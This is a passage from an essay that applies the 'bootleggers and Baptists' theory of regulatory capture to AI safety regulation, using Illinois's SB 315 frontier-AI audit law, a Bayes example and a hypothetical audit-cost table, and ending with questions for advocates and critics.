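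Motives matter when we have to take someone's word. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, testified in Illinois that three leading AI companies had reported that their own models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Hardly anyone outside the companies can repeat all the tests behind those reports, so it is reasonable to ask whether a company would have reported the same thing if it weren't true.

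An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this can make. Suppose we think there is a 20 percent chance that a lab's new model has some dangerous ability, and the lab then announces that it does. A lab with nothing to gain might announce this 90 percent of the time if the model had the ability and 10 percent of the time if it didn't. By Bayes' theorem, the announcement would raise our estimate to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69 percent.

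Now suppose the lab profits from alarm and would make the announcement 60 percent of the time even if it were false. The chance then rises only from 20 percent to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27 percent. The lab's motive makes the announcement much weaker evidence of danger, but it doesn't make it evidence that the model is safe. The chance would fall below 20 percent only if the lab were more likely to make the announcement when it was false than when it was true.

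Andreessen wanted people to process the statements of paid experts "appropriately". On these figures, that would mean discounting reports that nobody else can verify, but not arguments that anyone can check. The same would apply to opponents of regulation. A group that represents startups has something to gain by saying that a rule would ruin its members, so legislators should ask to see the members' accounts.

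### Yandle's case against the rules

Yandle did think that such rules often cost more than they deliver, and in 1983 he wrote that he had found countless cases in which regulations "imposed tremendous costs while delivering little if any benefit". In one case, regulators made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack. He argued that managers could have controlled pollution just as well for much less money if they had been free to meet a target for the whole plant. In another, new cars had catalytic converters that worked only with unleaded gas, and drivers who wanted to save money ruined the converters by filling up with leaded gas.

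These complaints are plausible, and they concern methods rather than aims. Yandle doesn't deny that the air was dirty. But he gives no figures for any of the complaints, and he chose cases that had gone wrong. To judge whether converters were a mistake, we would also have to count the drivers who bought the right fuel.

According to Carolina Journal, Smith and Yandle put the cost of federal regulation at $1.7 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year, or $14,768 per household, in their 2014 book. These figures don't include benefits. To judge whether a household came out ahead, we would also need to know the value of any benefits it got, such as cleaner air and safer medicines.

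Smith and Yandle have a stronger argument that depends less on whether each rule is good. They write that people who could be producing something useful instead spend their time and money on winning favors from politicians. This is a loss to society even if the resulting law is sensible. Estimating the loss still requires evidence about how much firms spend.

People who like the model can easily skip estimating a regulation's harms and benefits. When some authors applied it to the Food and Drug Administration's decision to regulate e-cigarettes, a reply on the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation called the theory intriguing but complained that they had let it "get out ahead of the facts on the ground". *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), in the journal *AI & Society*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, and reviews some proposals for preventing it. That potential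 is a good reason to read AI bills carefully, but anyone who thinks a particular bill would do more harm than good still has to estimate both.

### A $2 million audit

A hypothetical rule requires AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, at a cost of $2 million. One draft applies to every developer, and another applies only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Developer's annual revenue | Audit for every developer | Audit only above $500 million |
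|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.04% of revenue | 0.04% of revenue |
| Just over $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $4 million | 50% | Nothing |

Under the universal draft, the audit would cost the smallest firm half its revenue and the largest firm only a tiny share. Suppose 20 firms of the smallest size close as a result, and the largest firm picks up a quarter of their combined $80 million in sales. It comes out ahead if more than a tenth of that added $20 million is profit. It would then have a good financial reason to lobby for the universal draft, and could do so in the name of safety.

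The draft with a threshold costs the largest firm the same $2 million but exempts its small competitors, so the firm no longer has this reason to support it. The firm might still prefer the draft to something worse, or support it out of conviction.

A sincere advocate could back either draft. She might prefer the universal one because she thinks a small team could build something dangerous, or because she wrote "all developers" without thinking about what an audit costs. She might prefer the threshold because she thinks only the biggest companies can afford to train the models she fears. Nobody could tell from her sincerity which draft she would choose or which would help the large firm. A critic can do the division in the table to find out who gains.

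### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a real law of this kind, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in July 2026. Illinois became the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way, after California and New York. Its law is the only one of the three that requires an annual independent audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

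The audit requirement applies only to a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The first audits are due from 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets both conditions if that is later. A smaller company that trains such a model must still publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents, usually within 72 hours.

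The act therefore resembles the draft with a threshold. Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of startups and small AI companies, told legislators that audits were an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. That would be a strong objection to the universal draft, but under SB 315 a startup with $4 million in revenue does not need an audit unless a much larger company controls it. Kudon had a stronger point when he said that small companies that adapt large models might count as frontier developers. The act counts the computing power used in the original training as well as in later changes, so these companies might have to meet its lighter requirements.

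He also said that $500 million "is actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. The act has no formula for raising that figure. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful today. Starting in 2029, a state agency must report every year on any changes it recommends, but only the legislature can make them.

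Safety advocates have their own reasons to dislike the act's details. A startup with billions of dollars from investors but no product yet could train a frontier model without having to be audited. The auditor mainly checks whether a company has complied with the act and with its own published safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. If audits really did cost $2 million, a company could save money by skipping the first one, although a second violation could cost it $3 million.

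It is less obvious who the bootlegger would be. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill, but a month earlier Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was supporting a separate Illinois bill instead of the one OpenAI backed. Anthropic's chosen bill would have made developers liable if their models seriously harmed a child. SB 315 gives private citizens no right to sue, and only the state's attorney general can seek its main penalties in court. A company worried about lawsuits might well prefer this arrangement.

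OpenAI said it wanted a national standard, and legislators were copying other states' laws partly because industry lobbyists had urged them to. Following one set of rules is cheaper than following fifty, which gives labs a financial reason to support SB 315 that is unrelated to crushing startups. Jonathan Iwry, who studies AI accountability at the University of Pennsylvania, called the bill a positive development but worried that its modest standards might "get locked in as the long-term norm". If they do, labs could profit from the law because it requires so little of them, and the advocates who had celebrated it would be the natural people to defend it.

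None of this shows that SB 315 is a bad law. An advocate could know all of it and still reasonably think that a weak audit is better than none.

### Should anyone embarrass the Baptists?

According to Carolina Journal's paraphrase, Smith and Yandle recommend exposing bootleggers and embarrassing Baptists for supporting them. A sincere advocate should welcome the exposure, since she would presumably want to know if a lab's lobbyist wrote a clause in her bill.

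The embarrassment is harder to justify. People are usually embarrassed about something they have done badly, so the advice does seem to treat sincere people as at fault.

But people can be at fault without being dishonest. A driver who changes lanes without looking is careless, even if he wishes everyone well. An advocate is careless in the same way if she never looked and could easily have found out that a clause would ruin small firms without making anyone safer. If she couldn't have known, it is hard to see why she should be embarrassed. Smith and Yandle trace such coalitions to "forces rooted deeply in the human psyche", so it is odd to shame individuals for them.

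They may intend the embarrassment as a deterrent rather than a moral verdict. They also suggest leaving regulation to the states because that would raise bootleggers' costs, and embarrassment would similarly discourage advocates from lending their good name to a bad law. Advocates who expected to be embarrassed would probably read their bills more carefully. The idea is sensible, though limited, and it can work even if nobody is acting in bad faith.

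The phrase "supporting bootleggers" could describe everyone who backs a rule that some company also backs. If that were enough to disgrace an advocate, a company could ruin any bill it disliked by praising it. Companies are capable of such tactics. Dwight Lee writes on Econlib that bootleggers often respond to political attacks with "carefully calculated support for their attackers".

A critic could follow a fairer version of the advice by showing the advocate the clause and asking her to defend it. She may have a good answer, or she may ask the sponsor to change the clause. If she has no answer but keeps supporting it, he can fairly criticize her in public without claiming that she is lying.

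### Questions to ask about a draft

An advocate who wants to avoid this situation could ask herself some questions before she endorses a bill:

- What would it cost the smallest company that the draft covers, as a share of its revenue?
- Does it cover the developer I am most afraid of, even if that developer has no sales yet?
- Who asked for each amendment, and would I have accepted it from a company I distrust?
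- Would it be cheaper to pay the penalty than to obey?
- If every company withdrew its support tomorrow, would I still want this clause?
- What would persuade me that the law had stopped working, and who could change it?

Her critics have plenty to ask as well. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, her testimony for the technology trade association NetChoice, called the timetable for the audits unrealistic. Her members had an obvious interest in saying so, but legislators could test the claim by asking auditors how long they would need. A critic can raise other points in the same spirit:

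- Which clause helps which company, and by roughly how much?
- Would an exemption for small firms remove that advantage without losing much safety?
- How much of the case for the rule depends on reports that only the labs can check?
- How large would the danger have to be for the rule to be worth its cost?
- Who would profit if the bill failed?
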